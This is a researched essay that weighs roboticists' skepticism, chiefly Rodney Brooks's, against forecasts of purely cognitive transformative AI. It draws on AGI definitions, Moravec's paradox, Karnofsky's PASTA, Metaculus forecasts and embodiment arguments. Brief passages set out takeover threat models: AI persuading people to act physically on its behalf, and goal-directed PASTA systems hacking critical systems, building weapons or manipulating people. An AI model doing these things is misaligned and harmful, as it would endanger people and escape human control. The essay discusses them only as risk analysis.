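# Robotics Expertise and Forecasts of Purely Cognitive Transformative AI

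## What is being forecast, and what roboticists doubt

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it might arrive are based mostly on what software can do, such as writing programs, proving theorems, planning and holding a conversation. Robotics, the building of machines that sense and act in the physical world, has progressed more slowly, and many roboticists doubt that machines will soon match people at physical tasks. How much their doubt should lower expectations of transformative AI depends on how much of the transformation requires physical work.

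At the end of 2026, the gap between AI's cognitive and physical abilities is wide. AI proved famous mathematical theorems during the year, but no robot can reliably carry a parcel from a van to a house and put it down inside the front door. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from the summer of 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that he had yet to see a plausible demonstration of such a delivery.

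The nearest attempt still needs human help. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, is testing its four-legged robot Spot on the walk from van to doorstep. According to The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*, a human driver loads up to two parcels onto a conveyor belt on Spot's back, and the robot walks to the house and lets them down outside. A person must first steer it along each route, after which it can repeat the route alone at known addresses. Boston Dynamics' *Bridging the Porch Gap* presents Spot as a partner for the driver, with robotic arms doing the loading only "eventually". Robots already do well on pavements. The wheeled robots of one firm, Serve, cannot climb stairs, but PYMNTS's *Physical AI’s Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet* reports that they complete 99.8% of their deliveries.

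### Definitions with and without a body

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, set out what it meant by transformative AI in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a short definition, the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution, and a longer one that lists three developments, any of which would probably be enough:

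- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology powerful enough to drive the transition itself.

None of this explicitly requires robots, and Open Philanthropy stressed that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Its example was AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. The wording about scientists is less clearly limited to cognitive work, though. A system that performed all the functions of a chemist would also need some way to run experiments, which usually involves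 physical work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less clear term. It roughly means AI as broadly capable as a person, but definitions disagree on whether physical skills count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the cognitive abilities of well-educated people. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every "primarily non-physical" occupation. The median expert on that panel, assuming AGI comes this century, expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that it exists.

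Other definitions of AGI include physical work. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them, including a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Another definition requires automating most of the tasks that people do for pay, which include a great deal of lifting, cleaning and repairing. A third refers to replacing human brains in work such as running a mine or piloting an airplane. This one is harder to classify because the setting is physical but the machine replaces human judgement.

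Some researchers regard the narrower usage as a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, measures AGI by *cognitive* tasks, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition that excludes locomotion is hardly general. *Physical AI* (2026) instead names a separate goal, "Physical AGI": a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learns new skills without being redesigned for each task. The need for the adjective suggests that "AGI" alone has shifted towards meaning cognitive work. Two people can therefore give dates for AGI decades apart while agreeing about what machines will be able to do and when.

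Two narrower terms avoid most of this trouble. Remote work is work that a person could do entirely through a computer. Purely cognitive AI acts only through computers, networks and what it says to people, with no robots of its own. It can still have physical effects through other people or their machines, for example by ordering equipment, sending a protocol to a laboratory, hiring a contractor or persuading someone to act.

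Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that some jobs done mostly in person, such as teaching and pharmacy, need little dexterity (skilled handling of varied objects, including by touch), whereas car repair, plumbing and surgery need a lot. A robot with mediocre hands might therefore do some jobs that no purely cognitive system could.

### Three forecasts under one name

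People who argue about transformative AI tend to have one of three forecasts in mind, and often switch between them without noticing.

The most sweeping forecast is that machines will do most human labour. Nursing, building, cooking and repair are a large part of that labour, so a roboticist's expectation that robot hands will stay clumsy for another decade is direct evidence against an early date.

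A narrower forecast is that AI will transform research and desk work, including mathematics, software, design, law and administration. Under this forecast, robots matter only where the work has to wait for something physical, such as an experiment or a new chip factory. How often and how long it has to wait is an empirical question about laboratories and supply chains, and roboticists' knowledge of how hard it is to build a robotic hand answers only part of it.

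Another forecast is that AI will take control of institutions, infrastructure or weapons against people's wishes. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, observes that AI would now mostly have to act through humans to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Cheap and dexterous robots would remove the need for that cooperation. But the note adds that AI systems have already persuaded some people to act in the world on their behalf, so it is uncertain how much of an obstacle the absence of robots is.

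These correspond loosely to the items on Open Philanthropy's list, and they can come true separately. AI could do nearly all remote work while people still did the plumbing, and robots could take over most labour while staying firmly under human control. Surveys sometimes combine these possibilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which polled economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, describes a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people on many cognitive *and* physical tasks. Somebody who expects fast progress in cognitive work and slow progress in physical work agrees with half of that scenario, and respondents' growth forecasts for it cannot show which half accounts for most of the expected growth.

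### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between theorems and parcels is known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that animals have had roughly a billion years to evolve sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so humans find reasoning hard because they are new to it, not because it is inherently hard. Erdil adds that evolution will have heavily optimised a skill only if it is old and also made a large difference to survival and reproduction, as seeing and grasping did. Mathematics meets neither condition. On this account, people think walking and grasping are easy because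 nearly everyone does them about equally well and no one stands out. In December 2024 Erdil concluded that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, along with software engineering, before the work of mechanics and plumbers, and developments in mathematics in 2026 have fit that prediction.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the paradox on the grounds that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but AI researchers pay them little attention. Leaving those tasks out produces an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty, whether or not one exists across all tasks. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012, using ideas that mostly predated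 Moravec's book. Robotics could advance just as abruptly.

The essay also claims that open-ended reasoning in fields like law and science is still unsolved. This claim predates the proofs of late 2026, but they are limited evidence against it, because a computer can check a proof line by line and nothing comparable exists for a legal brief. Moravec's paradox describes the present gap reasonably well but is a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

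### What Brooks predicts

Brooks has attached dates to his doubts, which makes them easier to examine than most. He began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another sold thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories.

Brooks's best-known recent prediction, made in 2025, runs to the start of 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for people to be near unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. A laboratory video would not refute the dexterity prediction, because it is about deployable dexterity, but "pathetic" is harder to score. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, added that deployed hands may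 improve markedly within the decade and still be pathetic. His prediction is also compatible with a lot of commercially valuable robotics, since he expects useful robots with wheels for feet and simple grippers or suction cups for hands.

Most of his older predictions, from 2018, take the form "no earlier than". These are lower bounds, so treating them as his best guesses makes him sound more optimistic than he is.

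| Task | Brooks's date | His assessment in summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; will take "a lot longer" |
| Help elderly people physically with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one of the tasks |
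| Find its way around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030; by 2040, he hopes | Still open |

He now thinks the true date for robot care of the elderly is "much, much further away" than 2028. The hope for 2040 shows that he doubts at most a decade and a half of progress on robot hands, not that capable hands are possible. His reasons concern the data that developers collect and, above all, touch. None of these dates concerns theorem-proving, programming or persuasion.

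The current state of humanoid robots gives him considerable support, although the industry is growing very fast. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), citing the market research firm Counterpoint, puts worldwide shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over the first three quarters. Parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks down the roughly 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year by use. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing and logistics, the work people usually have in mind when they talk about replacing labour, therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months.

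MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, as calling those in the country's factories "only half as efficient as humans". In January Brooks complained that humanoids had shown no practical work, and that companies relied on teleoperation, or remote control by a person, whenever they showed a robot handling objects in front of a live audience. The first complaint is becoming outdated, since Counterpoint Research describes groups of humanoids on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. However, shipments measure only what customers will buy, and a robot's dancing in a park is no evidence that it can handle objects.

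### Four positions

There are four main views of what it would mean for purely cognitive AI if Brooks is right about the next ten years of robotics.

- Robots matter only for physical labour, so slow robotics delays the automation of plumbing and nursing and leaves forecasts about research, desk work and power roughly where they were.
- Thinking itself needs a body, so a system that has never acted on the world will fall short even at the desk, and the troubles of robotics are an early sign of it.
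- The physical world slows every route, because discoveries, factories and seizures of power all wait at some point for somebody or something to move, build or observe matter.
- Capable AI would solve robotics, which means that the roboticists' doubt holds only until AI is good enough at research to design the hands and train them.

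## The view that robots matter only for physical labour

A person can accept every one of Brooks's dates and still expect transformative AI within a few years. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least one route to transformation runs through computers alone, apart from physical work that people and existing machines can already do.
2. Progress along that route does not depend on robots becoming dexterous, either to build the AI or to put its results to use.
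3. Therefore, doubts about dexterity leave the date of that route unchanged.

This separability argument allows for plenty of physical work. Technicians can run the experiments that an AI designs, and construction workers can build the data centres it needs, as long as they work fast enough not to delay everything else.

Transformation begins when the first route to it is complete. Suppose a purely cognitive route would be complete in 2035 and a route that needs good robot hands in 2045. Delaying the second route to 2065 would not change when transformation begins. Slow progress in robotics delays transformation only if the robotic route would otherwise have been completed first.

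Good evidence supports the second premise for at least some kinds of thinking. AI went from school mathematics to famous open problems, while no robot learned to take a parcel indoors in the same years. The argument depends more on the first premise, which has less support. Proving theorems and writing software do not amount to an industrial revolution, so the argument works only if they lead to further changes that don't have to wait long for a laboratory or a factory.

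### Karnofsky's PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a route of this kind in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He imagines AI that can automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA could be one system or many working together. He focuses on it partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since he thinks something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

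Karnofsky argues that a shortage of minds limits progress, because new ideas come from people and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, so more ideas would lead to more systems, which would have more ideas. He thinks this loop could cause explosive progress even if the systems were only as good as humans at making more of themselves and never became much cleverer than people.

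Karnofsky illustrates how developers might train such a system with a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The AI's possible moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes. Human judges rate how much each AI is speeding up science, and the AIs adjust accordingly. Karnofsky calls this version wildly impractical. He expects developers to train separate AIs for separate roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, with other AIs as judges and managers.

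A person could make every move in the game at a desk. The moves include writing instructions for an experiment but not carrying them out, and Karnofsky does not say in the essay who would do the bench work. Yet he also expects that some set of AI systems will eventually do everything in science and technology that used to require a human, which taken literally includes pipetting, soldering and repairing microscopes.

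Which of these he means matters a lot. If PASTA includes the bench work, it needs robots or heavily automated laboratories, and a roboticist's doubts are directly relevant to when it will arrive. If people do the bench work, the separability argument applies, but a shortage of trained lab workers may then replace the shortage of researchers. The feedback loop also depends on physical inputs, because each additional copy of a PASTA system needs chips and electricity. More efficient software can stretch the existing supply, though probably not indefinitely.

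Purely cognitive AI would help most in fields where the experiments are computations, such as mathematics, software and much of AI research, which AI is already helping to speed up. In chemistry or medicine, it would be like having a very large supply of excellent theorists. How much they would accelerate a field depends on how often its researchers lack ideas rather than experimental results.

The dangers Karnofsky describes are also partly cognitive and partly physical. He suggests that PASTA systems with goals of their own might outsmart people, hack critical systems or develop more powerful weapons. Hacking doesn't require a body, but the robot armies he mentions are physical machines. Somebody would also have to make the bioweapons he gives as another example, and he allows that people could be manipulated into using the technology for the AI's ends.

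### How the wording of a forecast brings robots in

Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI lists three developments, any one of which is sufficient. Other forecasts require a single system to pass every test on a list, so the forecast date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. Adding one robotic task to such a list can postpone a forecast by years, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI's cognitive abilities haven't changed.

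People often treat two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus as short-term and long-term forecasts of AGI. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on the prediction market Manifold, also gives the full criteria.

| Kind of test | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
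| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, whose judges work hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, and the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions |
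| Other work on a computer | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

The most recent Metaculus medians taken at the same time for both questions, from the summer or early autumn of 2026, were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. By mid-November or later, the median for general AI had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. There are good reasons not to read the gap of three years and two months between the paired dates as an estimate of how long robotics will delay general AI.

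The easier question has requirements that have little to do with ability. The AI must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams during training, which is hard to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet, and a single system must do everything, including play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. It has since moved almost two years later despite rapid progress in AI, so the delay probably reflects the peculiar rules and developers' lack of interest in satisfying them.

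The non-physical tests also differ. The harder question has a much tougher Turing test and adds programming. It requires tasks that at least some humans can do, whereas the easier one requires tasks that a typical college-educated person would find easy. The list of tests has changed too. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, requires only a 90% average on the knowledge test, while the version on Manifold also requires 75% in every subject.

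Long lists of tests also produce later dates, because an AI has to pass every test. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of passing each of four independent tests by 2030. Its chance of passing all four is about 6%. To have a 50% chance of passing all four, it would need about an 84% chance on each. Real tests are not independent, because a better model tends to do better on all of them, so the chance of passing all four would be higher than 6%.

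The model car test is also easier than it sounds. The AI must assemble the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the developers can supply whatever hands suit the job. One successful demonstration is enough, and a credible statement from the developers that their system could do it may be too. Brooks's prediction is about hands that companies can deploy widely, so he could be right about 2036 even if a laboratory robot assembles the model Ferrari in 2029.

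A smaller forecast suggests that assembly is not the main source of delay. In about June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030, two and a half years before the June median for general AI on Metaculus, February 2033. Building a computer may be easier than building a detailed model car, but the robot has to be on sale, which is harder than a single demonstration. Only 19 people had answered, so this is weak evidence, but Metaculus forecasters are fairly optimistic about robots in general. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, they give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030.

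The gap has also shrunk quickly. In October 2025, the medians for Anthony's question and the harder one were October 2027 and June 2033, five years and eight months apart. Over the following year or so, the harder question's median moved two years and seven months earlier, while the median for Anthony's barely moved. Forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots, but they may equally be using the harder question as a general gauge of AI progress without thinking much about the car.

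Another Metaculus forecast makes the second explanation more plausible. Its median has superintelligent AI arriving 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI in the same set of medians. Either many forecasters imagine a superintelligence that cannot assemble a model car, or the medians are inconsistent. The superintelligence question had 357 forecasters and the others had about 1,800 or more, so differences between the groups may explain some of the inconsistency.

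### Late dates without robots

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave late forecasts for AGI even though its definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. If robots were the main reason for expecting AGI late, these forecasts should have been early.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely. The experts' date of 2050 therefore corresponds to roughly a 40% chance overall, and the chance would reach 50% in the later 2050s. The experts' forecasts also covered a wide range, with median answers of a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption.

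Part of the delay comes from the demanding milestone, which requires AI to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it were a mediocre air traffic controller. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also for when panelists agree that the milestone has been met, which could be some time after it happens.

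The panel's other answers suggest that much could change before then. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be that of a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% adds averages, the 20% combines medians, and the impact question does not exclude robots. But it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world before it qualified as AGI.

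Earlier surveys give another reason to doubt that physical work explains late dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 in 2023, compared with 2061 in a survey published in 2018. The 2023 survey asked when machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. So researchers who had to consider physical tasks gave about the same date as the panelists who did not. Because different people answered in different years, the comparison cannot show that the need for robots adds no delay. When the same researchers considered when machines could take over every *occupation*, rather than every task, their median was 2116. This seemingly minor change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

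The panel's forecasts are also somewhat old, because it answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI produced that autumn's mathematical proofs. Some of its short-term forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

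Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts less. A panel polled today would probably give earlier dates for non-physical AGI, although success at short-term predictions is only weak evidence of accuracy about 2050.

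Some forecasters expect transformative AI much later because they think it requires more conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that many uncertain events would all have to happen first, and that war, regulation or a pandemic could interrupt them. They give a 16% chance to one condition, that enough computing to match a human worker costs no more than $25 an hour. That condition alone reduces their overall estimate to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be, and it does not involve robotics. A commenter on the essay called the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive", because AI would probably be transformative well before it reached parity with people, and so might not need to meet every condition.

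Brooks sees two main concentrations of hype, the idea that humanoid robots will replace blue-collar workers and the idea that language models will replace white-collar workers. He objects to both on the grounds that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people assume the supply chains and customer support will simply appear. These difficulties could delay the automation of an insurance office as easily as that of a warehouse. The separability argument therefore addresses Brooks's claims about touch and fingers, but not his claims about scale.

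## The view that thinking itself needs a body

The separability argument assumes that AI can become very good at desk work while robots remain clumsy. Some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers have doubted this because they think a mind needs a body to understand the world. If they are right, the difficulties of robotics suggest difficulties for AI in general, and a roboticist's doubts should lower expectations for automating legal work as well as plumbing.

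If thinking needs a body, that would justify later dates for transformative AI only under two further conditions. The transformation would have to depend on abilities that only a body can provide, and a narrower set of skills, like those of Karnofsky's PASTA, might not include them. The body would also have to be one that engineers cannot yet build. If any body would do, the 55 million cleaning robots from Brooks's former company would seem to meet the requirement already. Doubts about robot fingers are evidence about desk work only if thinking depends on skilled hands, which is a much more specific claim than that thinking needs a body.

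### Situated but not embodied

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, distinguished situatedness from embodiment, which people often confuse. A robot is situated if it deals with the "here and now of the world" instead of abstract descriptions, and its surroundings directly influence what it does. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect its own sensations. A machine can have either property without the other. The examples below are from Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) and January 2026 scorecard.

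| Machine | Situated? | Embodied? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No | It deals only with the numbers |
| Airline reservation system | Yes | No | Its responses change with its database, but it only sends and receives messages |
| Talking robot face that responds to a person's words and movements | Yes | Not really | It has a physical presence but does not interact physically with its surroundings |
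| Industrial spray-painting robot | No | Yes | It corrects for gravity but repeats fixed movements without perceiving the object |
| Warehouse robot that avoids people and moves at a light push | Yes | Yes | It responds both to its surroundings and to physical force |

Brooks's examples don't include a modern AI agent that browses the web, runs code and reads the results. Applying his definitions to one is an extrapolation, but a small one, because the agent, like his airline system, is situated but not embodied. When its program crashes, the error message changes what it does next. It also has something like the feedback in Brooks's definition of embodiment, because its actions quickly alter what it perceives. But it has no weight or momentum and meets no physical resistance.

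A chatbot that answers unrelated questions is less situated than such an agent. In 1991 Brooks complained that traditional AI programs solved one problem after another in a model world without continuity, surprises or an ongoing history. A large software project has all three. Other people edit the files, tests fail for unexpected reasons, and shortcuts cause bugs later.

The computer scientist Etzioni (1993) made much the same point in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. The paper argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost less. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a software robot, or "softbot", that acted through email and file commands and used internet search tools as its sensors. Today's agents look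 much more like this softbot than like the mobile robots Brooks was building.

### The strong claim

The strong form of this view is that general intelligence is impossible without a body. Brooks came close to it in 1991, when he wrote that for an agent that does not perceive and take part in the world, "everything is random symbols". One reason he gave was that a program can define a word only by using other words, which need defining in turn. He thought that only physical contact with the world could end this regress.

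His other reason was the evolutionary history behind Moravec's paradox. Unlike Moravec, he concluded from it that perception and movement are a necessary basis for higher intellect. If this strong claim is right, machines could not reason well long before they moved well, a possibility that Moravec's view allows.

Brooks called the success of his own approach "an empirical question", and language models have since provided some of the evidence. He recounts that Alan Turing thought in 1948 that a machine would need sense organs and the ability to move around to learn languages. Turing therefore preferred to start with games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Brooks also discussed a ten-year project to enter an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected the regress to continue until the system had some form of embodiment. Language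 models have learned to write fluently and answer encyclopaedic questions, mostly by processing text. This is strong evidence against Turing's guess about languages and some evidence against Brooks, who was criticising a different kind of program.

Brooks's recent criticism of language models is milder. In *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 Newsweek interview, he calls them "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality". Grounding means connecting words to the things they refer to. He expects developers to use the models for their command of language and leave the core work to other software modules that obey guardrails, with people supervising. This remedy doesn't involve giving the models bodies. His latest discussion of embodiment, in the 2026 scorecard, is about robots. He objects that current training methods ignore a robot's forces and inertia and treat it as one of many "apps with legs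 and arms". That could explain why robots are clumsy without showing that software for proving theorems needs a body.

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy have defended something closer to the strong claim. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2024), quotes their 2023 statement that word meaning, in people and AI alike, must be "grounded in perception and action". Chalmers reconstructs a common argument that language models do not genuinely think, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none.

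He mainly attacks the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and argues that it could still judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. The concept of red may well depend on the senses, but he thinks the psychological evidence is strongly against mathematical concepts depending on them. He accepts that a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think, but this would be a fact about how human brains develop, which need not apply to machines.

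Chalmers's argument concerns what is possible in principle. Even if a pure thinker is possible, it could be far beyond what engineers know how to build, so forecasters need evidence from systems that exist.

### The Riemann proof and day-long tasks

Some of that evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and had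 said in March that the problem would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

Few tests of abstract reasoning seem more demanding than such a proof. If general intelligence needs a body because symbols are meaningless without one, a system without a body should not have been able to contribute much to it. The strong claim could still be right about what understanding is, but it failed to predict what AI without a body can do in mathematics.

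A defender could reply that Claude manipulates symbols without understanding them. Chalmers calls this "schminking", an activity that resembles thinking in every obvious way but lacks some hidden ingredient. The distinction may matter a great deal to philosophers, but it changes neither the proof nor a forecast of how such systems will affect mathematics.

Another reply is that Claude relied on the bodily experience of other people, namely Alpöge and the people who wrote the text Claude learned from. *Embodied AI as Science* describes a workshop talk arguing that even mathematics rests, more or less directly, on bodily experience. That may be true, and Claude may have acquired the results of that experience second-hand. But if second-hand experience is enough for work at this level, AI developers do not have to wait for better robots to get it.

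The more serious objection is that mathematics is a special case, since it needs about as little contact with the outside world as the games and code-breaking that Turing recommended. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. These views are compatible, because a wedding is much harder to score than a proof. But neither view makes success depend on having a body. Someone can plan most of a wedding by email and telephone, so if an AI did it badly, the fault would lie in its judgement or training, and a body would not obviously help.

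Software tests AI in a less closed setting than mathematics does, and AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent doing such a task has to change something, run it, find out what broke and adjust its plan, often many times. Its success suggests that Brooks was right about situatedness. One of his slogans in 1991 was "The world is its own best model", meaning that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of relying on an internal map. A software agent does the same without a body when it opens the actual file instead of relying on its memory of the contents.

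When the Riemann proof prompted talk of superintelligence, the AI researcher Yann LeCun quipped that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. He was answering Elon Musk, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). Driverless taxis do carry passengers, but they still sometimes need help from people. Brooks describes how Waymo taxis blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because too many of them were requesting confirmation from staff at dark traffic lights.

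LeCun's remark is a reasonable objection to the word "superintelligence", which suggests superiority at everything, but it is weak evidence about desk work. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but could not drive would show that one ability can exist without the other, as the separability argument requires.

### What a body might still teach

The weak claim is that some abilities, such as physical intuition or continuous memory, are hard to learn without a body. Mathematical proofs and software tasks do little to test this claim, because a programmer, for example, rarely needs to know whether a stack of plates will topple or how a wet cardboard box will behave when lifted.

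LeCun is the best-known defender of a related view. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun concludes that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. After 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he left to start AMI, which has a reported $1 billion in initial funding and is building "world models", AI meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

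This is a strong claim about the limits of text but only a weak one about the need for a body, because watching requires cameras but not hands. If LeCun is right, the best sign of progress towards general intelligence would be how well AI learns from video. Robots might benefit from that progress, but it would not depend on them. Brooks thinks work on world models could have real impact, though he finds much of the discussion confused. He ridicules plans to learn a world model by having AI play video games, because the games' programmers have already written the geometry and physics into the code.

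Poor physical intuition would still limit purely cognitive AI in some kinds of work. Such a system might design an experiment that is awkward to carry out, or give a technician instructions that overlook how a material behaves. The weak claim gives some reason to expect slower progress in engineering and laboratory science than in mathematics. How much slower depends on whether video, simulations and reports from human technicians can make up for the missing experience, and that question is still unsettled.

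Memory is a more general problem. When Brooks reviewed his predictions in January 2026, he wrote that conversational agents built on language models would need "some form of episodic memory" (memory of particular events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself. In 2018 he had expected agents that carry long-term context to be in use by 2025, which he now calls too optimistic. He wants an agent to distinguish what will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday from what has probably changed. He doesn't expect an AI system with an ongoing existence, even at the level of a mouse, before 2030.

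Success at day-long software tasks does not refute this point. An agent can finish such a task by keeping notes and rereading files, then start the next week's task having learned nothing from it. A human employee who never got better at the job would be much less useful in law or management, even if their work on a single day was brilliant.

But lasting memory does not obviously require a body. Brooks's own example of a system that is situated but not embodied, an airline reservation system, keeps its bookings from one day to the next. Learning from experience is harder than storing bookings, but an office inbox could supply a continuous stream of experience just as a robot's sensors could. Developers would need better ways for a model to store its experiences and keep learning after training, and they can work on both in software. If poor memory holds AI back, forecasts for desk work should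 be later, regardless of progress in robot hands.

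## The view that the physical world slows every route

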